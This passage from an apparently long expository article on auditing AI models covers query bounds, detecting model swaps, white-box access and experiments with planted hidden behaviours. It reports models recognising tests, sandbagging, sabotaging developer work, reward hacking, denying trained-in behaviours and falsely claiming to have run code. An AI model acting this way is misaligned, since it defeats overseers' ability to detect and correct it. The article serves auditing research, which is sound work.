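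The weak point is the assumption of randomness. A prompt designed to provoke a failure probably looks more like a test than an everyday question does. If the model recognises mainly the prompts on which it would otherwise fail, the audit can miss nearly all failures even when r is small.

### Is the service still running the audited model?

An audit covers only the version of the model that answered the auditor's queries. The operator may later update that version, compress it to save money or add instructions that users cannot see, without changing the product's name. An auditor without access to the weights can only look for such changes by comparing new answers with earlier ones.

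To notice a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, the auditor needs about 3,200 prompts on each version. Comparing the responses themselves usually takes fewer queries, because a change to a model tends to alter its wording on many prompts, not only those where it fails. But a difference in wording is not enough to show that the model has changed, since an unchanged model may also vary. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model gave 80 different answers to one question at temperature zero.

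Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore collect several responses to each prompt from the service and from a reference copy of the model, and test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test detected a range of alterations with a median probability of 77%. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced different distributions from Meta's published weights.

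A test of this kind needs reference responses for comparison. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can generate them by running a copy. If the model is closed, the auditor has to save responses at the time of the audit, ideally to a large secret set of prompts, and then use a new part of the set for each check. Otherwise an operator who recognises the repeated prompts could send only those to the audited version.

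A detected difference does not mean the new version fails more often, since a compressed model may word its answers differently but follow the rule just as well. Finding no difference is also weak evidence about rare failures. If two versions differ on a fraction d of prompts, the auditor again needs about 3/d prompts for a 95% chance of including one where they differ. If an update adds only a single failing prompt, detecting the change is as hard as finding that prompt.

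### Realistic prompts

Making the test more like real use addresses both rare triggers and the model's recognition of tests. Srivastava notes that the failure rates in testing and in use can differ by at most τ, the total variation distance between the test prompts and the real ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. If the test lacks a kind of prompt that makes up 2% of traffic but otherwise resembles real use, the measured rate may be wrong by up to two percentage points, no matter how many queries the auditor makes. However, measuring τ for long prompts would take an enormous number of samples.

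Realism can also change the result in ways that are hard to interpret. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, a second model responds to it and a judge scores the transcript. They gave the first model a real codebase as inspiration and ran each combination of models about 20 times. Most scenarios already had high realism scores, and the codebase hardly changed those scores. But in two of the four combinations for reward hacking (cheating on impossible coding tasks), realism rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average score for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the other.

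One explanation is that the models cheat less when the task looks real, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's results. Another is that the codebase constrained the scenario and left the auditing model less room to provoke cheating. The experiment can't show which is right, because nobody knows how often the same models cheat in real use. Information about the target behaviour, by contrast, raised the reward-hacking score. Transcripts from a related benchmark raised it in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, and much of the increase remained when the auditing model received only the benchmark's abstract. These scores are therefore better evidence that a failure is possible than of how often it happens.

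### Sampling from live use

Developers can take test prompts from real conversations instead of imitating them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point and let the new model write the next response. For GPT-5.4, the simulation got the direction of change right for 92% of the kinds of unwanted behaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

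The method can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. According to AlgeriaTech, the method exposed GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator and presenting this to users as a search. The method cannot reliably find behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to the same article. Rare failures are hard to find by sampling, since at that rate even a 95% chance of seeing one case takes about 600,000 conversations.

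Old conversations still only approximate future ones, because the earlier turns contain the old model's answers and people may ask a new model for things the old one could not do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attacks.

After release, the auditor can judge a random sample of the responses that users receive. The test inputs then come from deployment itself, so there is no separate test for the model to recognise. The zero-failure bound therefore applies to the failure rate in use during the sampled period. But any failures have already reached users by then, and the result does not cover later periods. The conversations are also private, so an outside auditor depends on the operator to provide a random sample.

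### Repeated audits

Models and users change, so one audit is not enough, and each repeated audit needs more queries to keep the overall chance of error low. Suppose an operator releases a new version every month and each version fails on 1% of prompts. With 299 prompts a month, the auditor has about a 5% chance of clearing any one version, but a 46% chance of clearing at least one of the twelve in a year. Using 546 prompts a month would keep that yearly chance below 5%.

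Repeating an audit does not help if the model recognises it, because the model can recognise the next one too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* presents a method for tracking changes in a model's behaviour over time. The method measures this recognition but does not remove it, and the paper calls recognition a blind spot of every instrument based on behaviour.

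Spreading the queries over time also helps catch failures that begin between audits. If a service answers 100 million prompts a day and begins to fail on 1% of them just after a monthly audit, about 30 million failures occur before the next one. An auditor who spreads the 299 queries over the month, at about ten a day, sees the first failure after ten days on average.

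## What does an auditor gain from knowledge of the model, its internals or its developer's help?

So far, the auditor has had to allow for every behaviour function that satisfies the promise. But a real model has a finite size, and an auditor who knows it can rule out most of these functions before the first query. The auditor may also get to see the weights or have the developer do part of the work.

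### A fixed list of prompts for every model of a given size

Suppose the behaviour function is one of at most 2^m functions, each constant or balanced. If the auditor draws k inputs at random, a given balanced function returns the same value on all of them with probability 2^(1-k). By the union bound, the probability that at least one balanced function in the class does so is at most 2^m × 2^(1-k), which is 1/2 when k = m + 2. Every balanced function in the class therefore returns both values on at least half of all lists of m + 2 inputs, and the same half works for all of them. An auditor who has such a list can classify any model in the class without error.

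If an auditor knows the architecture and software of a language model with 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each, and uses a fixed judge, each setting of the weights gives one behaviour function. The number of bits m is then 1.6 × 10^13, and the list has about 16 trillion prompts. At 1,000 queries a second, working through the list would take 507 years, compared with 1.6 × 10^489 years for an exhaustive audit on 100-token prompts.

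A similar list exists if every faulty model fails on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The union bound is then 2^m × (1 − ε)^k, which falls below 1 when k exceeds about 0.69m/ε.

| Model | Bits m | Time if faulty models fail on half of inputs | Time if they fail on at least 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program of 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 8 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 10^9 parameters of 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^10 | 185 days | 350 years |
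| 10^12 parameters of 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^13 | 507 years | 350,000 years |

The saving disappears if a faulty model may fail on just one prompt. A 100-token prompt takes only about 1,661 bits to write down, so a model with trillions of bits has ample room to store a prompt on which it fails. If the class contains such a model for every prompt, any list that leaves out a prompt misses the model that fails only on that prompt.

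For some classes, the list cannot be much shorter than m. There are 2^m linear functions on m bits, and for any m − 1 inputs, some non-zero linear function returns 0 on all of them. That function is balanced, but those inputs would not expose it.

Deutsch and Jozsa remarked in 1992 that their problem stays hard even when a small device computes f. The short list does not contradict them, because the union bound proves that a suitable list exists without showing how to find one. Confirming that a particular list works would mean checking up to 2^m settings of the weights. A random list of m + 21 prompts works for the whole class with probability above 99.9999%, but an auditor who uses it is again relying on chance, and could then test a single model with 21 random prompts.

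No balanced function in the class can pass a list that works for the whole class, whereas a developer can fit a balanced function to a short public benchmark. The developer must fix the architecture before seeing the list, however, because a component added later could store compliant answers to the listed prompts. The developer also must not train on the list, because training could produce a model that complies on every listed prompt but fails on one in a thousand others. That model would be neither constant nor balanced, so the list's guarantee, which assumes one or the other, would not cover it.

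### Fairness audits that use the model class

Researchers have worked out the value of knowing the model class in most detail for fairness audits. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company whose model accepts or rejects applicants. A regulator wants to estimate the difference between two groups' acceptance rates to within a tolerance g. The regulator knows the distribution of applicants and the class of models the company uses, such as linear classifiers, and can query the model on any applicant.

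Random sampling takes on the order of 1/g² queries, whatever class the model belongs to. Knowing the class can reduce this number, because each answer eliminates the models in the class that would have answered differently. The regulator can stop once all the remaining models have nearly the same difference between the groups, even without knowing which one the company uses.

The three-bit chatbot shows why this can take fewer queries than learning the model. Suppose the auditor knows that the chatbot either never reveals its password or reveals it on exactly the French prompts, exactly the blunt ones or exactly those with a forged authorisation. The auditor can find out whether the failure rate is 0 or 1/2 with one query, on 111, but needs two to identify which of the four functions the chatbot has.

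Yan and Zhang's optimal deterministic method treats the audit as a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer. It assigns a cost to each set of models that the answers so far allow:

- If the group differences of all these models lie within 2g of one another, the cost is 0, because the midpoint is a good enough estimate.
- Otherwise, the cost is one more than the cost of the set that remains after the best next query and the worst answer to it.

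No deterministic method can guarantee the tolerance with fewer queries than the whole class requires. For the failure rate of a function that is constant or balanced, the same recursion gives 2^(n-1)+1 queries.

Yan and Zhang also show that the number of queries needed is at most of order ln|H|/g², where |H| is the number of models in the class. As with the list of prompts, a large enough random sample gives a good estimate for every model in the class at once, so there is a fixed sample that does too. Simple classes can require far fewer queries. For linear classifiers with d features and well-behaved input distributions, the number is of order d·ln(1/g). With ten features and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is 46 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

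Knowing the class can also protect against a company that changes its model after the audit. The regulator can repeat the old queries, so the new model has to give the same answers to them. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would still be accurate for every model in the class that gives those answers.

Random sampling does not guarantee this. Suppose one group has 20,000 possible applicants and the regulator queries 10,000 of them, which is enough for a good estimate. If the class allows any combination of answers, the company can then change its decisions on the other 10,000 and shift the group's acceptance rate by up to 50 percentage points.

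Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a class of models can fit any labelling of the inputs, no audit gives better protection than random sampling, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. In such a class, the answer for one applicant gives no information about the others. If an audit queries 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants in each of two groups, a company could show equal acceptance rates during the audit, then accept the remaining 9,000 in one group and reject the remaining 9,000 in the other. The overall acceptance rates would then differ by 90 percentage points.

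Godinot and colleagues also experimented with common models for tabular data and found that those better at fitting random labels were easier to manipulate. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

The theorem is consistent with the fixed list of prompts. The answers to k yes/no questions can form 2^k patterns, so a class of 2^m functions can produce all of them only if k is at most m. The size of a trillion-parameter model alone therefore rules out no pattern of answers to fewer than 16 trillion queries.

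The optimal method is also impractical for large models. According to Godinot and colleagues, Yan and Zhang proved that the number of queries it needs is hard to compute or even approximate, and tested their more practical method only on linear models with small datasets. This second method has to train many copies of the model.

The later paper *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) assumes no knowledge of the model class. Its method estimates a function's Fourier coefficients, which measure how closely the function's answers match each linear function. For uniform inputs, these coefficients equal the amplitudes at the end of the Deutsch–Jozsa circuit, but a classical auditor has to estimate them from many queries. To estimate the difference between two groups, the method still takes on the order of 1/g² queries, apart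 from logarithmic factors, which is no better than random sampling.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study the largest difference between any two of several groups. They also address what determines the number of queries, a question Yan and Zhang had left open. Their answer extends the star number, a measure from learning theory. The star number of a class of models is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a reference model and, for each input in the set, another model that differs from the reference on that input and no other in the set. If a faulty chatbot may fail on any single prompt, the star number is the number of prompts.

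Ajarra and Basu define a version of s for comparisons between groups. They prove that any audit needs at least on the order of s or 1/(2g) queries, whichever is smaller. For a tolerance of one percentage point and a 5% chance of error, that is about 47 queries if s is 50 or more, and about nine if s is 10, again ignoring a constant factor.

They also consider the case where the company falsifies answers. If the chance of a false answer is always below one half, a robust version of their method needs the same order of queries, plus an extra number that depends on how often the company lies.

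### What the weights add

When the auditor has the program that computes f, the gap between deterministic and random tests is measured in computing time. A random test runs the program a few times and rarely errs. A deterministic test might be made nearly as fast by derandomisation, which means replacing an algorithm's random choices with fixed ones. The usual tool is a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into an input that looks random to any program of limited size. The auditor runs f on the input from every possible seed. The answers are all the same if f is constant, and close to half of them are 1 if it is balanced. If certain problems require exponentially large circuits, as most complexity theorists believe, there are generators with seeds so short that the number of seeds grows only polynomially with the size of the program, and the exponential gap disappears for an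 auditor who has the code.

Rare failures remain hard to rule out even when the auditor has the weights. Deciding whether a program ever returns 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked for all programs would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. The auditor may still succeed on a particular model whose structure makes the analysis easier.

Srivastava calculates how many samples a white-box auditor needs to estimate the average harm a model causes in use. The auditor has a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the input contains a trigger. The probe's quality γ is the fraction of trigger inputs it recognises plus the fraction of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses has γ = 0. For an estimate within r of the true value, with a probability of at most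 η of missing that tolerance, Srivastava gives a sufficient sample size of

18/(γ²r²) · ln(12/η).

The auditor has to collect this many samples from each of the deployment and evaluation distributions. If the probe is right on 95% of both kinds of input, γ is 0.9. For a tolerance of five percentage points and η = 5%, the formula gives about 48,700 samples of each kind.

Srivastava contrasts this result with his lower bounds for black-box audits, but the comparison is uneven because only his white-box auditor may see deployment samples. A black-box auditor who could judge the model's responses to deployment prompts would need only about 740 such prompts for the same tolerance, by Hoeffding's inequality. In this comparison, access to deployment prompts helps far more than the probe does.

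The proof also contains an error. It weights the average harm on flagged and unflagged inputs by each group's share of inputs, but Srivastava's estimator omits these weights. Suppose 1% of the evaluation prompts contain the trigger, and the model fails on all of those and no others. With the 95% probe, most flagged prompts are false alarms, and the estimator converges to a failure rate of 17% on trigger inputs instead of 100%. More samples do not correct this. An auditor could restore the weights and divide by the trigger's share, but would then need a sample with enough trigger inputs, which black-box auditors already struggle to get.

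### How much access should auditors get?

White-box access is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets, manual attacks and automated attacks that use only the outputs |
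| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as word probabilities that can guide an attack |
| De facto white-box | Attacks that use gradients, study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning, but no copying of the weights |
| White-box | All of the above, and copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Study of the training data, methods, source code and the developer's own tests |

A gradient shows how small changes to the input would affect the output, so an attacker can use it to move towards a failure instead of finding one by chance. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that a model does not normally show. An auditor with white-box access can also test the model separately from the filters around it, whereas a black-box auditor sees only the combined effect of the model and its filters.

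A black-box auditor can confirm any failing prompt that such an attack finds. But if the attack finds none, the auditor cannot bound the failure rate as they could after a random sample with no failures, because the attack did not draw its prompts from a known distribution.

Developers worry about leaks and may prefer to limit access. In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as tests of its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. To protect the weights, they suggest interfaces that let auditors run any procedure on a model without copying it, secure research sites, and legal safeguards like those for audits in other industries. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had.

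Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in the opinion piece *Fade to grey*, broadly accept this criticism of black-box audits but warn that deeper access has drawbacks. Black-box methods work on any model, while white-box methods have to be adapted to each one, which is expensive when platforms change quickly. Each fact an auditor takes on trust from the platform saves queries but gives the platform another chance to cheat. For example, the platform might hand over a doctored dataset that the auditor cannot distinguish from a representative one. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore recommend assumptions that are "as dark as possible", meaning close to black-box, and legal powers to check whatever the platform discloses.

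The value of white-box access also depends on how well auditors can interpret what they see. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for explaining the internal mechanisms of neural networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They find it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with important failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. Auditors therefore have reason to use these methods alongside behavioural tests. The case for gradient attacks and fine-tuning is no weaker, because an auditor can use them without understanding the mechanism behind a failure.

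### Help from a developer the auditor does not trust

A developer can also help without revealing the weights, by doing most of the testing. Couteau and colleagues study interactive proofs in which the developer claims a failure rate and the auditor checks the claim without trusting the developer. The auditor must usually accept a claim close enough to the truth and reject one too far from it. The gap g is the distance between these two limits.

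Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests. The auditor wants to accept the claim if it is exactly right and reject it if the true rate is more than one percentage point away, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. A simple version of the spot-check protocol works as follows:

1. After the developer has fixed the model, the auditor draws about 351,000 requests at random and sends them to the developer.
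2. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports a 1 for each wrong refusal and a 0 for every other response.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the share of 1s is more than a quarter of a percentage point from 10%.
4. The auditor picks 740 of the requests at random, runs the model on them, judges the responses and rejects the claim if any result differs from the developer's.

An honest developer fails only if the sample is unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most 2.5%. If the true rate is more than one point from 10%, the rate in a representative sample is more than three quarters of a point from 10%. To pass step 3, the developer must then falsify more than half a percent of the results, or over 1,750 of them. The chance that 740 random checks miss all of these is less than 2.5%.

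Without help, the auditor would have to judge about 74,000 responses. In general, the developer's help reduces the auditor's work from order 1/g² to order 1/g, while the developer does order 1/g². Couteau and colleagues also give a version in which the developer first reports only the total number of failures. The developer then splits that total between two halves of the sample before learning which half the auditor will examine, does the same for that half, and so on down to a single response. This takes several rounds but greatly reduces the data the developer has to send.

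No protocol can reduce the auditor's work much further. Suppose the developer switches to a model that differs on a fraction of inputs slightly larger than g, but answers the auditor's questions as if it had not. The auditor can detect the switch only by querying one of the changed inputs, which takes on the order of 1/g queries. The auditor and developer together also need on the order of 1/g² queries, because otherwise an auditor could carry out both sides of the protocol alone and estimate a failure rate with fewer queries than estimation requires.

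Certainty still requires many queries, even with the developer's help. Couteau and colleagues prove that if a protocol always accepts a true claim of, say, 10%, the auditor and the developer must together query a constant fraction of all inputs. Similarly, in the constant-or-balanced problem, a helper cannot shorten the proof that a function is constant.

The quadratic saving from the developer's help applies to failure rates well away from 0 and 1, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests or answers questions wrongly. It does not apply to the claim that a model never fails, because an auditor working alone can test that claim against a failure rate above g with only order 1/g random queries.

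If the requests come from real users, the auditor still has to collect the whole sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for rates away from 0 and 1, no amount of interaction reduces the sample size below order 1/g², because only the auditor's own samples are trustworthy evidence about what users send. If the requests are synthetic and come from a public generator, the auditor needs only order 1/g of them. The parties can take the generator's random seeds from a public event that nobody can predict or control, such as a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model.

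Many auditors can then use the same set of requests, and the developer has to run the model on it only once. In the example above, a set accurate for 100 rules at once needs about 719,000 requests, roughly twice as many as for a single rule. The developer still has to judge the responses separately under each rule. Each auditor must also keep its choice of spot checks secret until the developer has reported the results.

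The spot check assumes that both parties judge responses the same way. If they disagree on some responses, an honest developer will fail some of the checks, so the auditor has to tolerate some mismatches. Couteau and colleagues show that this tolerance reduces the usable gap by twice the average disagreement. With a gap of five percentage points and disagreement on 1% of responses, three points remain, and both parties need nearly three times as many evaluations. At 2.5% disagreement, no gap remains and the protocol gives no guarantee. Both parties also have to fix their judges before the test, and the protocol does not check how far they disagree.

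A result from synthetic requests applies only to the generator's distribution. If real requests differ from it by a total variation distance of one percentage point, the overall failure rate can be wrong by at most one point. The error can be much larger within a small group, up to 20 points for a group that makes up 5% of the synthetic requests. The developer also has to repeat the evaluations whenever the model, the generator or the rule changes.

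## Do audits find behaviours planted in real language models?

The lower bounds on queries apply to the worst model that a promise permits. To test audits on real language models, researchers train a behaviour into a model, give the model to an auditor who does not know what the behaviour is, and check whether the auditor's report is correct. Auditors often succeed with far fewer prompts than the bounds require, but they miss many behaviours and sometimes flag harmless models.

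### AuditBench

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an early automated auditor that uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 56 versions of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. All of them were also trained, some lightly and others more strongly, not to admit the behaviour when asked.

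The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if a judge found one of them right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 times in all. Every set included ordinary chat, and 12 of them added one more tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
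|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches of varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the response, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text with no conversation around it. In the second technique, it writes a message that a user might send instead of writing an answer. Both are black-box methods, although an ordinary chat window does not offer them.

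None of the three techniques helped when the agent had to write each prompt itself, but they became the three best tools when a second model wrote 20 or 100 different prompts at a time and collected the responses. Batching increases both the number and the variety of prompts, so the comparison does not show which matters more.

The five white-box tools, which read or alter the model's activations, helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the lighter training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. These results are weak evidence against white-box access in general, because the agent could not fine-tune the model or attack it with gradients.

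How a model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with lighter training, the easiest group, and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with stronger training, the hardest. Batched text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, while no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar split. Its white-box method, which compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, did much better than earlier methods on document-trained models, but on conversation-trained models it hardly improved on the baseline.

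Success also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Even in the easiest group, it identified a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of seven runs would find the behaviour 95% of the time. With a one-in-16 chance per run, that figure drops to 36%.

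These success rates don't measure false alarms, because every model in the test had a planted behaviour and the agent was not penalised for wrong guesses as long as one of its ten was right.

### Evidence that auditors did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the output of each tool separately and found that good evidence often did not lead to a correct guess. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without batches, the agent never used it. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the model about a third as many prompts as agents without them, and half of these agents spent those prompts on ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped agents identify models that agree with mistaken users, raising success from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but success on animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents also sometimes misread the evidence. For a model that grows more and more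 excited during a conversation, the summaries described this behaviour, but agents reported flattery.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran into the same problem when they tested Anthropic's own audit. Three of their five models had learned to sabotage work for Anthropic but had not been trained to hide it. The audit used about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

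The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Scores for individual conversations almost always reflected the sabotage, but it was not visible in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour.

### The sandbagging game

An attempt to delete a company's files is easy to recognise as sabotage. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could, is harder to recognise. A single wrong answer may be a genuine mistake, so the auditor has to show that the model could have done better.

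Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave this task to one team of three to four people. In a trial game with five simple models, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the three benign models. The final game used five harder models. The table gives the team's stated probability that each was sandbagging, first after 160 person-hours without training the models, then after another 80 in which the team could train them.

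| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team got one verdict right in the first phase and two in the second, whereas coin flips would get 2.5 right on average. The team's probabilities may overstate its confidence, because to win, it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model.

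The team's most instructive mistake was about Yew, a copy of a small model that they already had and knew to be benign, with extra layers that changed nothing. They expected a more capable model and read Yew's ordinary errors as deliberate.

In the first phase, the team mainly read responses and looked for prompts that improved the scores. A white-box probe for deception flagged Cedar, but the team did not trust the probe and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

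Training gave better evidence. Cedar's scores rose sharply after it was trained on one correct solution, which exposed its sandbagging. However, the same procedure also raised Baobab's score on a science test by ten percentage points, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time before training Oak this way, but later analysis showed that doing so would have raised Oak's score by 35 points on the only test where it was sandbagging.

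Taylor and colleagues state that they cannot "provide statistical guarantees" with ten models and one team. Even if the final five models were a random sample from some population, one correct verdict in five would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between 0.5% and 72%.

### How much a hint helps

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues gave their auditors the easier task of identifying which of two similar models had an undesired behaviour. A guess would be right half the time, and the auditors could also ask for hints.

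Two of the six rounds used image classifiers. In the first, the faulty classifier labelled any image containing a small red triangle as a truck. A gradient-based test identified it 82% of the time. A hint that trucks were over-represented in its training data raised this to 100%, though the auditors never reconstructed the triangle.

The other four rounds used language models:

- One model had secret instructions and invented personal data about its user. The auditors extracted the full instructions without a hint.
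- One claimed that incurable diseases have cures. A hint to ask for stories about cancer patients showed that it preferred happy endings, but the auditors did not work out the full behaviour.
- One promoted the detergent brand Tide. Prompts about related topics made it invent companies with Tide in their names.
- One had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The auditors found this by comparing how the two models handled book titles, after a very strong hint.

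General benchmarks gave weak signals or none. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the version of the study on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference, concludes that effective audits of language models need some hint about the inputs that cause the behaviour. The first language-model round is an exception, perhaps because the secret was text in the model's input, which the model could repeat.

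### Why a few hundred prompts can be enough

A hint changes which prompts the auditor tries. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million overall, but on one in five of the prompts about a certain subject and on no others, so that one prompt in 200,000 is about that subject. An auditor who samples from ordinary use needs about three million prompts to see a failure with 95% probability, while one who knows the subject needs 14 prompts about it, because the chance of seeing no failure in 14 is 0.8^14, or about 4.4%.

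Between these extremes, the number depends on how often the auditor happens to ask about the subject.

| Share of test prompts on the subject | Failure rate in the test | Prompts for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000, as in ordinary use | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| All | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

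An auditor who asks about the subject 1,000 times as often as users do needs about a thousandth as many prompts. This is consistent with the lower bound of order 1/ε, because the proof of that bound puts the failures on the inputs that the auditor is least likely to try. The behaviours planted in these experiments were ones that people already worry about, such as flattery or political bias, so an auditor would probably ask about many of the same subjects.

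The calculation also suggests why varied prompts work well. Suppose the subject is equally likely to be any of 2,100 candidates and the auditor has 2,100 prompts. Using one prompt on each candidate gives a 20% chance of exposing the behaviour. Using 14 prompts on each of 150 candidates lowers the chance to 6.8%, because the auditor will probably never reach the right subject. Repetition helps once a hint or an odd response has shortened the list.

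Odd responses help because a language model returns text, while the behaviour function returns a single bit. In the proof of the lower bound, all compliant answers are the same, so the auditor learns nothing useful before the first failure. In AuditBench, the models that flatter only Anthropic researchers revealed a clue before the first failure. When they had to write a user's message, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which helped the agent decide what to try next. Using the tool that made the models write these messages, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so with ordinary chat.

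All of this requires a behaviour that appears often when the model is prompted on the relevant subject. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller language model. Only seven showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the original model.

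Kane and colleagues also built five pairs of models in which one model misbehaved only when its instructions contained a certain kind of statement. They tried ten standard attacks and collected 100 responses per attack from each model. The two models in each pair showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates, so the faulty one could not be identified from 1,000 responses per model.

### Missed behaviours and natural ones

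A prompt that makes a model break a rule proves that the model has a fault, even if the auditor found the prompt by luck. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that the model has no fault. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects it as often as the average AuditBench run but never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden behaviour falls from 50% to 33% for models like the group that is easiest to audit, and to 44% for models like the hardest group. With the best tool on the easiest group, it falls to 12%.

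An auditor of a new model doesn't know which of these figures applies. Behaviours that arise naturally may differ from all the planted ones and could be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a natural behaviour may be more spread out. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that models fine-tuned in this way are unrealistically easy to detect and so make poor tests of auditing methods.

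Natural behaviours could also be easier to find. The sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game had learned to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that planned to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt to the auditor's methods.

The AuditBench models also showed a behaviour that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of 11,060 audit transcripts, the model kept writing after its answer and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

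Automated searches also find unplanned behaviours in models that researchers have not modified. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogue more than 1,300 behavioural patterns. They observe that such behaviours have become harder to find as models improve, and that people often discover them only after widespread use. One of the models they searched, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Kane and colleagues report that their own test prompts did not trigger this behaviour and that only the large search found prompts that do. The same search found no prompt that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

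Kane and colleagues then trained a random 5% of the adjustable weights in a small add-on to the model, using examples of each behaviour. The model reached 64% of the effect of full training for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two. This supports the search's negative results and does not depend on finding the right prompt. However, the method needs fine-tuning access and examples of the suspected behaviour, and they have not established how often it misses a behaviour.
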